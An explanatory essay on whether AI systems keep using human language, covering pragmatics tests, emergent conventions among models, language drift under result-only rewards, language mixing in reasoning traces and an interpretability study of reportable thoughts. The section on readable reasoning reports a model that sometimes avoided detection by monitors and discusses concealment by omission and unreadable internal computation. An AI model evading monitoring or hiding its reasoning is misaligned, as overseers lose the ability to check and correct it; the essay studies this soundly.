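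People and models could understand each other even if no one settles whether models have beliefs. Futrell and Mahowald think it is now hard to maintain that the best models do not understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people. They describe a test in which models learned that an invented word, "glart", could name a group of aliens or the act of pleasing someone. The models then had to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the test's designers intended, and added that the analysis might change if "glart" did not take a subject and object the way "please" does. This was a single prompt, and Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend judging models this way. The prompt also came from a paper published in 2025, so it may have been in the model's training data.

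### What a speaker implies

In *The Goldilocks of pragmatic understanding* (2023), Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models can infer what a speaker implies. In one example, someone asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and gets the reply "I wore gloves." The model had to decide whether the reply meant yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

Most types of model did little better than guessing. Models further trained on instructions written by people did much better, and GPT-4 was right about 86% of the time when it reasoned step by step, roughly the same as the average person. Understanding implied meaning therefore seemed to depend on how people had trained the models as well as on how much text the models had learned from. The test was narrow, because each reply had only two possible interpretations.

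*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), by Kefan Yu and colleagues, used a more demanding design. Each item gave two plausible remarks for the same situation, and the model had to infer what the speaker intended and explain why someone might choose one remark over the other. Yu and colleagues tested 22 models at different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text showed some sensitivity to what speakers intend. Larger models and those trained on more data did better, and further training on human examples and preferences also improved performance.

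Models can also fail such tests for reasons other than a lack of understanding. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 interpreted hints at least as well as people, but it did badly at recognising unintentionally tactless remarks. It often replied that there was not enough information to tell whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, it usually chose correctly, so its earlier answers reflected caution rather than an inability to make the inference.

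These results suggest that models can recover many of the intentions people convey indirectly. They don't show that an independent mind, such as an alien's, could do so without the record of human intentions that the models learned from. That record includes many stories in which people hint, joke and misunderstand each other, often with the author explaining what a character meant.

### Conditions for keeping human language

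AI systems might not keep using the language they learned from us. The four causes of communicative abilities lead to different predictions, and each prediction depends on how people train and use the systems.

| Cause | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computation | Only results earn a reward, and long messages use up time or memory | Systems will use whatever form is most efficient, even if people find it hard to read |
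| Shared environment | Systems keep learning about the world people live in | Many of their concepts will remain translatable, even if their words change |
| Social need | A message earns a reward only if people understand it | Human language will survive wherever people read the messages |
| Transmission | New systems keep learning from human text | They will go on inheriting human language |

An AI system that learns from human text inherits human language, but later training that rewards only results may push it towards a different code. Which one it ends up using will depend on the relative strength of these two influences.

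### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can establish conventions without help from people, as Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They put models into groups of 24 to 200 and paired them at random. Each model in a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a common list. Both received a reward if their choices matched; otherwise, they received a penalty and were shown each other's choice. Each model had a record of only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

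The groups still settled on a shared name, as the signalling game would predict. But some names won more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference for them at the start. In the simplest signalling games, separate populations are equally likely to reach any of the possible codes. Two groups of the same language model may be more likely to reach the same code, because the models share biases that affect how they respond to success and failure.

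Ashery and colleagues also found that a few models that always used a different name could make the whole group switch to it. Human conventions sometimes change in the same way. AI systems that talk mainly to each other could therefore move away from human usage without anyone intending it. The experiment is only weak evidence that they would, since the models chose from a fixed list and had no need to express anything new. The models had also been trained on text about human conventions, so their ability to form conventions was not independent of ours.

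### When only results earn a reward

Earlier experiments had shown language drift, in which a system that starts with a human language gradually uses it in ways people do not. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in English over objects such as books and hats. When both agents continued to learn from the results of their negotiations, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers prevented this by keeping one agent fixed.

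Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela tested possible remedies for language drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. When the reward depended only on the German, the English could become a private code, and it did drift. Rewarding probable English sentences helped preserve the grammar, but words could still change meaning. Also requiring the English to match a picture helped preserve the meaning. This fits the predictions about social need and a shared environment, though people had to build each pressure into the training.

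More recent models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for drift on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Its developers then trained a successor, R1, with examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers reported that this reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. If so, the writing that worked best for the task was somewhat different from the writing that people could read most easily.

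Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models at different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, a Qwen model trained only to predict text switched between Chinese and English in 14.8% of its answers. After training on human examples and preferences, it switched in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with rewards for correct answers, switched in 77.4%. Li and colleagues also found that another model mixed languages more as this kind of training continued.

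This is what we would expect if rewards for pleasing people preserve ordinary language and rewards for results allow it to change. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. In tests by Li and colleagues, R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its answers and R1 in 27.1%, although only R1 was trained with a reward for consistency. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may have arisen because they generated the answers by always taking the most probable next token.

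Mixing languages sometimes seems to help. For QwQ-32B-Preview, "undefined" is one token, while two Chinese equivalents each take two tokens and are more ambiguous. When Li and colleagues restricted the model to Chinese, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but it did better with Chinese alone on questions from Chinese university entrance examinations. The models do not always use the most efficient language, perhaps because they have learned from so much English mathematics.

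*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems, but mostly while reasoning, and tend to give their final answers in the language of the question. This supports the prediction about social need, because people judge the answer but usually not the reasoning. The drift is also very mild, because the model uses existing languages, and someone who reads both Chinese and English can still follow most of what it writes.

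Language could also change in a different way when models learn from other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare features of the original text disappeared, and later models produced increasingly poor and repetitive text. This resembles iterated learning in people, where uncommon forms are also the most likely to be lost. The decline was much smaller when each model also learned from a tenth of the original human text. Systems that keep training on human writing should therefore be less likely to lose human language.

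### Can people still read the reasoning?

People can learn less than they want to know from a model's written reasoning, even when it is in fluent English. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where it was instructed to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text.

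Astra has therefore not clearly abandoned human language. A model could make its reasoning less informative by leaving things out, as people do, without changing what any word means. Such concealment is a different problem from drift in meaning, because a person might understand every sentence and still not learn what the model was doing.

Future designs could bring a larger change. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers were worried about this, mainly because other companies might take the method further. More of the computation would then happen between the written words, and eventually people might not be able to read any of the steps. The prediction about limits on computation makes this plausible, because a network that can solve a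 problem internally does not need to write out each step unless writing it helps or someone rewards it.

### Thoughts that a model can put into words

Even in current models, most internal processing never appears as text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines which internal states its Claude models can report. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token now or later. The average matters because a pattern might lead to the word "orange" in one sentence for reasons unrelated to oranges.

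In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" while the model was writing "crookedly", so the model could evidently represent something it was not writing.

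The researchers then divided the internal pattern for each concept into a part that the lens could describe in words and a remainder. The part linked to words accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. When they swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. What the model reported therefore depended mostly on the part linked to words.

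The rest of Claude's processing also affects what it writes. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, although the word "past" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. People, too, use grammar correctly without thinking of the rules. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the human brain, noting that we adjust our posture without noticing but can describe a plan to go shopping.

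If models and people both have a small set of thoughts they can report and a much larger amount of processing they cannot, conversation between them need not reach everything in either mind. The similarity is not good evidence of convergence, however, because Claude learned from people's descriptions of their own thoughts. The 6–7% figure also does not mean that the other 93% consists of thoughts no human could understand. Variance does not measure how much a model is thinking, and the main version of the lens looks only for concepts that one token can name, so the remainder could include ideas that take a whole phrase to express.
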